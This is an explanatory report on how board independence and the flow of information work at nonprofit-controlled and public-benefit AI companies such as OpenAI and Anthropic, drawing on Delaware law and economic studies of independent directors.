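# Board independence and information flow in capped-profit and nonprofit-controlled AI companies

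## Which AI companies have unusual boards, and what are the boards for?

A company's board of directors chooses its chief executive and is responsible for what the company does. In most companies, the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors look after the shareholders' money. Two of the leading AI developers work differently. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit chooses the directors of the company that runs the business. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, a trust has the right to elect most of the board. Both companies raise money from investors who expect a return, and both say their purpose is to make advanced AI good for humanity. The unusual boards exist mainly for when those two aims conflict.

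### What a board does

OpenAI and Anthropic both incorporated their businesses in Delaware, as most large American companies do. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. In practice, the directors of a large company do little of the managing themselves. They choose the managers, approve the largest decisions and monitor the results. According to the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, the board's tasks include long-term strategy and hiring and firing executives, and directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor whether senior managers obey the law. The corporate governance principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also make boards responsible for deciding how much risk a company should take, and of what kinds. At an AI developer, that could include deciding whether a new model is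 too dangerous to release.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards the organisation and its purpose. Roughly, care means that directors inform themselves before they decide, and loyalty means that they put the organisation ahead of their own interests. Courts seldom punish a director for a decision just because it turned out badly. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and the board acted carefully and in good faith.

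An independent director has no job at the company and no tie to it that could sway their judgment, though rules differ on which ties count. A chief executive who also sits on the board helps supervise their own work. The OECD recommends having enough independent directors on the board and its key committees for the board to judge managers objectively.

### Who chooses the directors, and whom they serve

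How a board behaves depends largely on who appoints its members and what the law requires them to pursue. The table compares an ordinary company, a nonprofit, a public benefit corporation (PBC) and a PBC with an added trust.

| Kind of board | Who chooses the directors | What they must pursue | Who can hold them to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Shareholders | The interests of the corporation and its shareholders | Shareholders, by vote or lawsuit |
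| Nonprofit | Often the sitting directors | The charitable purpose | State attorneys general |
| PBC | Shareholders | A balance between shareholders' financial interests, a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company's conduct affects | Shareholders, by vote; those with a large enough stake, by lawsuit |
| PBC with a trust, as at Anthropic | The trust for some seats, other shareholders for the rest | The same balance as in any PBC | The trust, by removing directors it elected; shareholders, as in any PBC |

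A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its board doesn't have to weigh owners' profit against the charitable purpose. In a nonprofit-controlled company, a nonprofit body chooses the directors of a for-profit company, which is meant to give those directors some of the same freedom.

The PBC, which Delaware introduced in 2013, is a milder device. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the three interests in the table, but the statute does not rank them. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Listing greatly lowers this threshold for companies this large. At the $83 a share that Anthropic (2026) set for its stock market debut in November, some 24,100 shares would be enough. OpenAI's business was worth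 around $500 billion in October 2025, when its shares were not listed, so a plaintiff would have needed about $10 billion of them.

Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by lawyers, advocates and a former OpenAI employee, called a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless in practice" and pointed out that no reported case had enforced it. A Delaware court has since ruled on PBC directors' duties for the first time, in a case explained in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). A private PBC that needed cash had agreed to a financing that would let investors increase their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated it, and the court dismissed the claims in July 2026. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value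 for shareholders, but the court held that PBC directors must keep balancing all three interests even then. It also applied a statutory safe harbour, under which PBC directors have done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and someone of sound judgment would approve it.

That ruling gives a PBC board considerable room to put its mission first, and about as much to put profit first, so it matters who appoints the directors. But Not For Private Gain noted that a PBC director elected by a nonprofit has the same duty to balance interests as one elected by investors, and may honestly conclude that profit should win in a particular case. The nonprofit could dismiss that director, but any replacement would be bound by the same law.

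### OpenAI from 2015 to 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, Kahn (2019) described its founding as a stand against the idea that giant corporations will inevitably control powerful new technology. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) compared OpenAI's early tax filings, which gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

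In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years in computing, staff and supercomputers, and that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. It therefore set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, as what it called a "capped-profit" company, whose investors can earn no more than a fixed multiple of their investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

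The nonprofit's board stayed in charge. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the later version of the structure, in which the nonprofit wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, that controlled the for-profit. Employees and most investors held their interests through a separate holding company, and Microsoft had a minority economic interest. These interests gave them a claim on profits but no control.

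Under the operating agreement, the contract that governed the for-profit arm, the company's duty to its mission and to OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles, would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits everyone. Investors and employees had to sign agreements accepting that priority even at the expense of their own stakes, and OpenAI put the warning in large purple boxes at the start of the paperwork. This priority went well beyond a PBC's duty to balance, and it was easier for the public to enforce because the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervised the nonprofit's board, which ran the company.

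OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its board to hold stakes in the for-profit at any one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including any decision on payouts. The rules did not cover employment, so a director who worked for the company but owned no part of it could still vote on payouts. In March 2019 the board had five outside members and three employees: Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The charitable foundation of one outside member, Reid Hoffman, was an investor in the for-profit. Whether such a tie makes a director less independent depends on the definition used.

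The board's duty was to the mission, so the mission's wording mattered too. OpenAI's filing for 2024 dropped both the reference to building AI that "safely" benefits humanity and the phrase about financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor quoted by Gioino, argued that this will make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. OpenAI answered that it had changed the words to serve the same goal. It had already used almost the same shorter sentence in its 2019 announcement, though there it went on to promise to try to build "safe AGI".

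### How the profit cap worked

Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times the sum they invested, and any return above that cap went to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, an example TechCrunch gave at the time. If that stake produced $4 billion, the other $3 billion went to the nonprofit.

Few investments return 100 times their cost, so a cap that high would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe to investors and staff. It also expected lower caps in later rounds, negotiated separately for each investor. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". With a cap of nine times, a $10 million investment could return at most $90 million.

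The caps ended in October 2025, when OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all the PBC's owners now hold the same type of ordinary stock, which rises in value in proportion to the company. In May 2025, OpenAI had argued that capped profits made sense when a single AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but less sense with many strong competitors. *Not For Private Gain* objected that removing the caps would transfer potentially extraordinary wealth from the public to investors. In exchange, the nonprofit received a 26% stake and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Under the old terms, it would have collected all further profit once every investor had reached a cap, whereas it now gains about 26 cents from each further dollar of company value, before any extra shares.

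The cap was also a matter of arithmetic, so it would have worked even if the directors knew very little about what was happening inside the company. Putting the mission ahead of profit, however, required somebody to notice when the two conflicted and then decide what to do.

### The structures today

OpenAI Group PBC (OpenAI PBC) has run OpenAI's business since October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Taylor, the board's chair, announced the change in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated conditions for it. The Foundation's power comes from special voting rights, so its 26% stake doesn't measure its control, although Gioino treats it as if it did.

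Anthropic is also a PBC, and has been publicly listed since November 2026. *Who controls powerful AI?* (Reuters, 2026) reports from the company's filing that its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a special class of stock with the right to elect a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on certain other matters. The filing created five classes of common stock, and according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), only one was for sale.

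The closest comparison among other frontier developers is xAI, Elon Musk's company. It incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required an outsider to assess its compliance every year, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. xAI has since given up that status, and no nonprofit or trust ever chose its directors. Google and Meta build their models inside conventional listed companies whose shareholders elect the board. When OpenAI restructured, TribLive noted that several AI companies had become PBCs but only OpenAI's would answer to a nonprofit's board.

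### Why the founders wanted such boards

OpenAI's founders wanted to raise money from investors without giving them control. Anthropic's reasoning, set out in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, starts from externalities, the harms or benefits that a deal imposes on people who had no part in it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price, but the general public has no contract with an AI developer and so no way to demand compensation for the risks it bears. Anthropic believes that those risks could be exceptionally large, and that laws and social norms have not caught up with them. Yet in an ordinary company, directors' incentives all favor shareholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue them, and companies often pay directors in stock as well.

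Anthropic's PBC status allows its directors to weigh the public's interests, but it does not make them accountable to anyone if they fail to do so. The trust is an attempt to add that accountability. Anthropic expects the trustees to intervene in extreme events rather than in everyday business, where it thinks safety and commercial success mostly go together. One of its examples is making sure that the company's leaders have reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks when they might prefer to be first to market. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as the company's outside lawyers, add in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders did not think Anthropic could lead on safety unless it also led in technology and sales, so a pure charity would not have suited them.

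Such arrangements can put investors off. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* said the old structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. In a May 2025 letter, its lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of how the company was governed, according to Obsolete, a newsletter that obtained the letter. Obsolete also noted that Bloomberg had reported one of the funding rounds in question as oversubscribed. Investors had reportedly grown wary after the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Some wariness was to be expected if the board was to put the mission first, since such a board could make decisions that cost investors money.

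But a board can put the mission first only if it finds out in time that something is wrong, and all of these structures are vulnerable on this point. Managers know far more about a company than the people overseeing them, which economists call information asymmetry. Suppose a safety test on a new model goes badly a week before its release. The staff who ran the test report to managers, who report to the chief executive, who reports to the board. At Anthropic, the trustees are one step further away. The news can be delayed or softened at any of these steps, even if nobody lies.

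Ordinary boards have the same problem, but they get more help with it. Outside auditors check the accounts, and if the company is listed, its share price gives directors a rough daily indication of how it is doing. Neither helps much in judging whether a company is developing AI responsibly. The legal standards assume that directors are well informed. The OECD expects them to satisfy themselves that the company's main information systems are sound, and *The Delaware Way* warns them not to blindly accept what managers tell them. Anthropic's trustees can also request information from the company, with some exceptions. All of this helps a director or trustee who already has a question in mind, but someone who has never heard of the failed test has no particular reason to ask for the results.

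## Why does a board know mainly what management tells it?

Almost everything that directors know about a company usually comes from the people who run it. If managers don't tell the board about a failed safety test, directors might still learn of it by chance, from an employee's letter or a news story. Nobody has to plan this dependence on managers, because it follows from the way boards work. It also gives managers more power over decisions than their formal position suggests. Economists have studied the problem for decades, mostly at companies that exist to make money.

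### How news reaches the directors

Outside directors work part-time. Most have another job or are retired, and the full board meets only occasionally. The pay can also be modest. In Denmark, where nonprofit foundations control many large companies, a foundation's directors earned a little over $13,000 a year on average, according to *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018). Few people working on those terms will read test reports in their spare time.

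The chief executive's staff usually draft the board's agenda, write the papers and decide who will present them. A subject that isn't on the agenda gets little attention, and papers that arrive two days before a meeting leave directors little time to check them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) notes that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to approve the annual report as it stands.

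Other employees may see things differently, but they report to the chief executive, who has a say in their pay and promotion. Going over the chief executive's head to a director is a serious step, and a director who encourages it may seem to be undermining the person the board chose to run the company. The board may also have no other insider to ask. As the boards of S&P 500 companies became more independent, the share on which the chief executive was the only insider rose from 27% in 2001 to 39% in 2006, according to a survey cited in *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (Ravina and Sapienza, 2010). The paper also cites the investor Warren Buffett, who has often argued that executives keep independent directors uninformed.

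Technical risks also have to be simplified for the board. Suppose an AI developer's evaluators measure how often a new model can help with a cyberattack. They might report that the model succeeded in 12 of 60 trials, that they had only four days for testing, and that better prompts could have doubled the success rate. A manager condenses this into a paragraph about "moderate" risk, and the board sees a slide with an amber light. Each step is reasonable, since directors can't read everything. But few directors could infer from the amber light that testing lasted only four days, and the people best placed to explain the rating are the ones who made the slide.

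### Five ways a board can miss the news

A board may be unaware of something important because management lied, but there are several other possible reasons. The table uses the example of a new model that fails one of ten safety tests a week before its release.

| What goes wrong | What happens to the news | What a director might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | The chief executive knows of the failure and does not tell the board | Nothing, unless someone else speaks up |
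| Late disclosure | The board hears about it after the release | The dates, when it is too late to use them |
| Selective framing | The board hears that the model passed nine tests | That nobody mentioned the tenth |
| False statement | The board hears that the model passed every test | A conflict with some other record |
| No report to management | The evaluators take the failure for a fluke and tell nobody | Nothing, and asking the chief executive would not help |

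It is often hard to say who is to blame when a board is misinformed, because people can make false statements in good faith and every summary leaves something out. An executive who presented results selectively may truthfully reply that the full results were available to anyone who asked. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it, which could mean anything from sharing information late to lying.

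If management never learned of a problem, a more honest chief executive would not help the board find out about it. This matters a good deal in AI, because a model may have a dangerous ability that nobody has tested for. Even if the board and the chief executive trust each other completely, both can then be wrong about what the model can do.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

Aghion and Tirole wrote the standard economic paper on the problem. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Their theory covers any superior and subordinate, and they use a board and its management as one example.

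In their model, a board can approve one project or none. At the start, neither the board nor management knows how any of the projects would turn out, and at least one would be very bad for each of them, so neither wants to choose blindly. Management finds out about all the projects with probability e, and the board with probability E. Either can raise its chances by working harder, at a growing cost. A board that has found out picks its own favourite project, which is worth B to it. If only management has found out, it proposes *its* favourite, which is worth αB to the board on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. If neither knows anything, no project goes ahead. Before counting the cost of its own effort, the board can therefore expect

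E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose, for illustration, that the board has a 10% chance of finding out, management has a 90% chance, and α is 0.8. The board then makes its own choice 10% of the time, management's proposal goes through 81% of the time, and nothing happens the other 9% of the time. The board gets about 75% of B on average. If it rejected every proposal it could not check for itself, it would get only 10%. The board is therefore better off approving proposals it cannot check, even though management then makes most of the decisions and the board still has the formal right to reject them.

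The basic model behind this conclusion assumes that the project management prefers is never worse for the board than doing nothing. That assumption suits ordinary business better than AI safety, where the fear is that releasing an AI model could be much worse than not releasing it. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one of the plausible projects would harm the board. If management can prove which one, the board should approve nothing until management has ruled that project out.

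That strategy requires what they call hard information, which the other side can verify immediately and at no cost. Soft information is only a recommendation. The raw results of a safety test are fairly hard information, at least for someone who can interpret them. An assurance that the model is safe to release is soft, and much of the technical argument linking the results to that assurance is also soft for a part-time director.

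Management's real authority grows when the board has too much to oversee or when a decision is urgent. It also grows when several overseers share control, because each has less to gain from looking into the matter and they may all have to agree before they can intervene. Directors may also hold back deliberately, to build a reputation for intervening only when it matters. Sometimes managers may act without prior approval, and the board can reverse their decision later. It will do so only if the decision does more damage than reversing it would. Withdrawing an AI model that millions of people already use could do a lot of damage.

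In this model, closer supervision makes managers search less, so the board receives fewer proposals worth having. Managers put in effort partly because they hope to get their favourite project, worth b to them. The return on extra effort is (1 − E) × b, where E is the board's chance of finding out. If E rises from 10% to 50%, that return falls from 0.9b to 0.5b.

Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes. In those cases, more checking simply makes people behave better. AI safety involves both kinds of work. A board can check, without discouraging anybody, whether the staff ran a required test. But whether the required tests cover the right dangers depends on the staff's initiative, which the board might reduce by repeatedly second-guessing them.

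### Why a stricter board may hear less

Managers also decide how much to tell the board, and the same model shows when they will keep quiet. Suppose management can give the board information that makes it easier for the board to investigate. A better-informed board gets its own way more often, and when it does, management receives only a fraction β of the value of its favourite project. When the board knows nothing, management gets its favourite project if it is informed itself, which happens with probability e. Management therefore gains from sharing information only if β is greater than e. An executive who is 90% likely to be informed, and who would keep only half the value if the board chose, has good reason to say nothing. If the executive had the formal right to decide, informing the board would not carry this risk.

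*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) examines the two jobs that most boards do, advising the chief executive and monitoring them. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but the board can use the same information to overrule them. Since an independent board is more likely to do so, the chief executive tells it less. Shareholders may therefore sometimes be better off with a board that is friendlier to management.

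In a simplified example with invented numbers, a chief executive knows of a problem with a project. If they tell the board, its advice is worth 2 to them, but the board might overrule them, which would be a loss of 10. If the chance of being overruled is p, telling the board is worth 2 − 10p, so the chief executive gains from disclosure only when p is below 20%.

With a friendly board that overrules 10% of the time, disclosure is worth 2 − 1 = 1 to the chief executive, who therefore speaks up. If new, more independent directors raise that chance to 40%, disclosure is worth 2 − 4 = −2, and the chief executive keeps quiet. A board with no other source then never learns of the problem and never overrules the chief executive, whereas the friendly board would have done so 10% of the time.

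At an AI developer, the threshold could be much lower than 20%. Part-time directors may have little useful advice on a technical problem, and the executive could lose a great deal from a delayed release. If the executive gained 0.5 from the advice and lost 50 from being overruled, they would stop talking once the chance of being overruled passed 1%.

The argument assumes that the chief executive controls what the board can learn. Suppose instead that the stricter board has a 50% chance of discovering the problem on its own. The chief executive then loses an average of 50% × 40% × 10 = 2 by keeping quiet, the same as by telling the board. If discovery is more likely, or there is any penalty for having hidden the problem, telling the board becomes the better choice. An independent source of information is therefore useful to a board even when it finds nothing new, because it gives management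 a reason to disclose problems.

There is some evidence of a trade-off between monitoring and advice. *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2009) examined companies where most independent directors served on at least two of the board's three main committees. These boards monitored better: they overpaid executives less, they based decisions to replace the chief executive more on performance, and their companies manipulated reported earnings less. But they gave weaker strategic advice. This would fit with management having become more guarded, though directors with heavy committee work may have had less time for strategy.

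Committee work can also keep directors away from managers. *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* suggests that independent directors may be more willing to question managers but get fewer chances to do so, because they spend more time on committees without managers. The same could happen with a safety committee made up only of outsiders.

### What happened when companies had to add outsiders

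It is hard to test whether outside directors help, because companies choose their own boards. A company in trouble may bring in outsiders to reassure investors, and a simple comparison would make the outsiders look like the cause of the trouble. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) avoids much of this problem by using a rule change. In 2002, an American law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, required listed companies to fill their audit committees entirely with independent directors, and the stock exchanges soon required a majority of independent directors on the whole board. Some companies already complied and others had to change, so any difference in how the two groups did afterwards is more likely to come from the new directors than from the companies' own choices.

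A draft of the study, *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2007), covers 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005. To estimate how hard each company was for an outsider to understand, it uses the number of stock analysts who forecast the company's earnings, how accurate their forecasts were, and how much they disagreed. Few analysts, large errors and wide disagreement all suggested that insiders knew much more than anyone else.

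On average, adding outside directors neither helped nor hurt, but the effect depended on how easy it was to get information about the company. Where it was easy, a typical increase in the share of outsiders (one standard deviation) went with a return on assets (yearly profit as a share of everything the company owns) that was 1.6 percentage points higher. Where it was hard, the same increase went with a return 2.2 points lower. Companies' market value relative to their assets followed the same pattern, with a gain of 11% in the first group and a loss of 17.8% in the second. Companies seemed to understand this, since those that were harder for outsiders to learn about had fewer outside directors.

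Kay and Vojtech (2015) criticised this method in *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes* because the companies that had to change their boards were not a random group. They had chosen less independent boards before the rules came in, and whatever led them to do so may also have affected their later results. Many companies were already moving towards independent boards. In South Korea, where the law requires large companies to fill half their board seats with outsiders, such boards appear to have raised companies' market value.

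How hard it is for a board to get information can also change. After the American rules came in, companies that had to add independent directors generally became more transparent, possibly because the new directors insisted on better reporting. A chief executive may tell a stricter board less if everything else stays the same, but the board can also demand better reporting.

### What directors' share trades reveal

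Ravina and Sapienza tried to measure how much independent directors know by looking at their trades in their own company's shares. Insiders in the United States may make such trades within limits, but must report them to the regulator. Directors who know little about the company should earn no more on these trades than other investors would, while directors who know as much as the executives should earn about as much as the executives do.

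The study used more than half a million trades at 10,654 companies between 1986 and 2003. Executives who bought shares in their own company beat the market by an average of 12.1% over the next 180 trading days. Independent directors at the same companies did 2.1 percentage points worse but still beat the market by about 10%, which suggests they were informed about their companies. Independent directors on the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, earned 1.9 points more than other independent directors over the same period.

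The directors' sales are better evidence than their purchases of whether they learn what executives would prefer to hide, because a well-informed outsider could buy at a good moment without learning it. Most sales by insiders do no better than the market, since people also sell to spread their risks or raise cash. So Ravina and Sapienza looked at sales before sharp falls in the share price and around restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Independent directors and executives both did better than the market in these cases, which suggests that the directors often knew of serious trouble before the public did.

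But independent directors knew less at companies where they were probably needed most. Ravina and Sapienza ranked companies by the number of provisions restricting shareholders' rights, a common measure of weak governance. Executives and independent directors had equal trading profits at the best-governed companies, while at the worst-governed, executives beat the market by 21% and independent directors fell further behind them.

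The study covers only directors who trade, and only about half of the independent directors at an average company did so in a given year. Those who did not trade may have known less. Some may instead have known important news that was not yet public, which the law forbids insiders to trade on.

Gao and Huang later found, in *Independent Director Tenure and Corporate Governance*, that executives' trades become more profitable and more opportunistic the longer the independent directors have served. They suggest that the directors grow closer and more loyal to the executives. This complicates the theory of friendly boards, because a chief executive may well tell more to directors they have known for years, but those directors may also be less inclined to act on what they hear.

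### Foundations that own companies

None of the companies in these American studies was controlled by a nonprofit because of its mission. The Danish foundations that Hansmann and Thomsen studied are a closer match. A founder, typically late in life, gives a controlling stake in the company to a nonprofit foundation, whose directors generally choose their own successors. The directors receive a fixed fee and no shares, and the only outsider that can remove them is the state, in extreme cases. Such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg.

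On average, these companies have been about as profitable as other Danish companies, and their earnings have been steadier. Standard theory predicts that they would do badly, because nobody with money at stake is watching the directors. This comparison may make them look slightly better than they are, because foreign buyers often take over the most profitable of the other companies, which are then no longer counted.

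Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008 to see which foundations did best. They scored each foundation on features that put some distance between its board and the company, including no more than two shared directors, a separate office, other companies to oversee and outside shareholders. They also counted a general charitable purpose. Each extra point on the 0-to-5 scale was associated with a return on assets 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference when the average return was 5%.

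But distance helped only up to a point. Returns were highest where some of the foundation's directors, but no more than a quarter, also sat on the company's board. On an average foundation board of six, that means one or two people. Returns were lower where the two boards shared more directors than that, or none. Hansmann and Thomsen suspect that one or two shared directors keep the foundation informed while leaving it independent enough to judge the company. The evidence is thin, because only 7% of the companies, or about eight, had no shared directors.

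Profitable companies can also more easily afford separate offices and outside directors, so higher profits might lead to more separation. However, the foundations' 1998 scores predicted the companies' profits a decade later, while 1998 profits did not predict later scores. The link disappeared when the researchers looked only at changes within each company over time, but that test was weak because few foundations changed their arrangements during the period. It is also unclear what the scores measure. Foundation directors who keep their distance may be harder for managers to win over, or they may feel more strongly that they are standing in for the founder. Hansmann and Thomsen could not separate the two explanations, but they thought only the second could account for how well these companies do. If they are right, the Danish results may have more to do with motivation than with information.

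The study's most relevant evidence for AI safety may be its account of Danish savings banks, which it left out of the main sample. From 1988, Danish law let savings banks become companies controlled by foundations, and it required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the board of the bank they were overseeing. Seventeen savings banks converted, and only six survived to 2009. Some collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and the foundations' directors received part of the blame for poor monitoring. Denmark dropped the requirement in 2011. Many banks with ordinary owners also failed in that crisis, so the case proves little by itself. But it concerns a board's failure to notice a rare and serious danger, and a study of average profits can easily miss such failures.

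### What changes when the mission comes first

Investors who fear for their money can demand information from a company, and if they don't like the answers they can sell their shares or perhaps sue. A Danish foundation has no owners to do this. Private citizens generally can't sue its directors for managing badly, and the regulator checks only whether they have obeyed the law and the foundation's charter. OpenAI and Anthropic do have investors, but investors ask mostly about revenue, costs and competitors. The mission is supposed to protect everyone else, and they have no regular way to ask anything. The attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit can ask on the public's behalf, but they are even further removed from the laboratory than the directors are.

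A share price shows directors what investors, rather than management, think of the company. Hansmann and Thomsen counted a stock market listing in a foundation's favour for this reason. But the price reflects expected profit. It would probably fall if investors thought an unsafe model would bring lawsuits or a ban, so directors can learn something about safety from it. But it leaves out any harm the company will never have to pay for, and it might even rise on news that the company had cut its testing short to beat a rival to market.

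Staff incentives also matter, because most safety information starts with staff. Many employees of AI companies own shares or hope to. Someone who reports a problem with a new model may delay its release, and a long delay could reduce the value of their own savings and their colleagues'. Hansmann and Thomsen draw on a well-known economic argument that if a company can measure only some parts of a job and pays people for those, they will neglect the rest. A fixed salary may work better, provided people care about the job for its own sake.

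Sales and release dates are easier to measure than success at preventing a disaster. A company that forbids its overseers to own stock but pays its researchers in shares has addressed the financial conflict of interest only for the overseers. However, many people join these companies because they believe in the mission, and a serious accident could also make their shares worthless.

The basic mechanism in the research on profits should also apply to safety, because it requires only that managers know more than the board and that the two want somewhat different things. Both conditions hold at an AI developer. The gap in knowledge is probably wider than in most industries, and because the directors are supposed to put the mission first, they will sometimes want something that costs the company money.

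The measured effects are much harder to transfer to AI companies. Duchin and colleagues found that outsiders lowered profits at companies that are difficult to understand, and an AI developer is surely one of those. But if a board of outsiders delayed a lucrative model because it was dangerous, profits would fall, and the board would count as a failure in a study of this kind even though it had done its job. Hansmann and Thomsen's scale has a similar limitation. They designed it to measure how strongly a foundation's directors focus on the company's performance, especially its profits, so a high score would do little to reassure someone who wanted the directors to focus on anything else. Five years of annual profits also provide very little evidence about disasters that might happen once in several decades.

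Ravina and Sapienza's results are encouraging about what independent directors can learn, but they concern financial news, which companies have well-developed channels for reporting. Accountants work to common standards, outside auditors check the figures, and the audit committee meets the auditors. This may help explain why members of that committee made the best trades among the independent directors. A safety committee could do a similar job at an AI developer, but there is still no agreed list of tests that a new model must pass, so a director who receives a clean report may not know which tests are missing from it.

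## What does the law entitle directors to know?

Delaware law lets a director see almost any record the company holds, but this right is of limited use to a director who doesn't know what to look for. Managers have some duty to pass serious warnings upward, though courts rarely punish anyone for failing to. The law also protects directors who rely in good faith on what managers tell them.

### The right to look

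If management refuses a director's request to inspect company records, Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets the director go to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court. In 2019 that court ruled on a request from John Schnatter, the founder of Papa John's, who was still on its board but had fallen out with the other directors. According to Duane Morris' *Director Access to Corporate Books and Records*, the court affirmed that directors have "virtually unfettered" rights of inspection. Morris James, a Delaware law firm, adds that a director's access should at least equal that of the other directors, so a chief executive can't normally show documents to friendly directors and withhold them from a critic.

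Shareholders have a much weaker right. The table follows the current text of section 220, as reproduced by CounselStack.

| | Director | Shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Nearly all company records | A set list, mainly minutes, papers given to the board, annual accounts and directors' independence questionnaires |
| Acceptable purpose | Anything reasonably related to being a director | Anything reasonably related to being a shareholder, described in some detail |
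| Who has to prove it | The company must show that the purpose is improper | The shareholder must show that the purpose is proper |
| Records beyond the list | Included | Only for a compelling need, with clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential |

The director's right covers only existing records, so a director can't use it to make an engineer explain a test result or to get a report that nobody wrote.

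The right to inspect records belongs to the directors of a particular corporation, which matters when a nonprofit controls a company. The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI PBC are separate corporations, and the results of a safety test would normally be the PBC's records. Someone who sits on both boards can demand them as a director of the PBC, but someone who sits only on the Foundation's board apparently can't, because section 220 gives directors access to "the corporation's" records and does not mention those of a subsidiary.

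The Foundation could use its own right as a shareholder of the PBC, but that right covers only the shorter list. The list would include a test report only if the PBC's board had received it in connection with a decision, and the Foundation would most need to see the reports that never reached the board. Its power to replace the PBC's directors probably gives it more leverage than section 220 does. Anthropic's trustees are not directors either, so they depend on what the company has agreed to give them and on the trust's rights as a shareholder.

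### Protection for directors who trust management

Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on what its officers, employees and board committees report. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts, if the company chose the experts with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the subject is within their expertise. H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, part of an open legal textbook, explains that directors can't be expected to verify every detail.

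Suppose the head of safety falsely tells the board that a new model has passed all its tests. Directors who believed this would ordinarily be safe from liability. A director who had already heard from staff that the model failed would find it harder to claim good faith. The rule is sensible, since few people would join a board if they were liable for every lie told to them. But it gives directors little legal reason to look for bad news.

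The same protection extends to the board of a nonprofit without shareholders, unless its charter provides otherwise. But the section refers to reports from "the corporation's officers or employees", and the managers of OpenAI PBC don't necessarily work for its nonprofit parent, the Foundation. Read literally, the section would protect a Foundation director who relied on those managers only if they qualified as carefully chosen experts on the matter. A court might well read it more generously.

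### The duty to have a reporting system

Directors can't use this protection to justify having no source of information. Their oversight duty requires them to set up a reporting system for central risks and respond to its warnings. It is also called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over alleged illegal payments to doctors for referrals. Shareholders sued Caremark's directors for failing to prevent the alleged payments. The judge approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing, but wrote that a board must make a good-faith attempt to ensure that the company has an adequate reporting system.

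As LexPlug's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* summarises the modern test, directors can be liable in two situations:

- They utterly failed to set up any reasonable reporting system for risks critical to the business.
- They had a system but consciously ignored the warnings.

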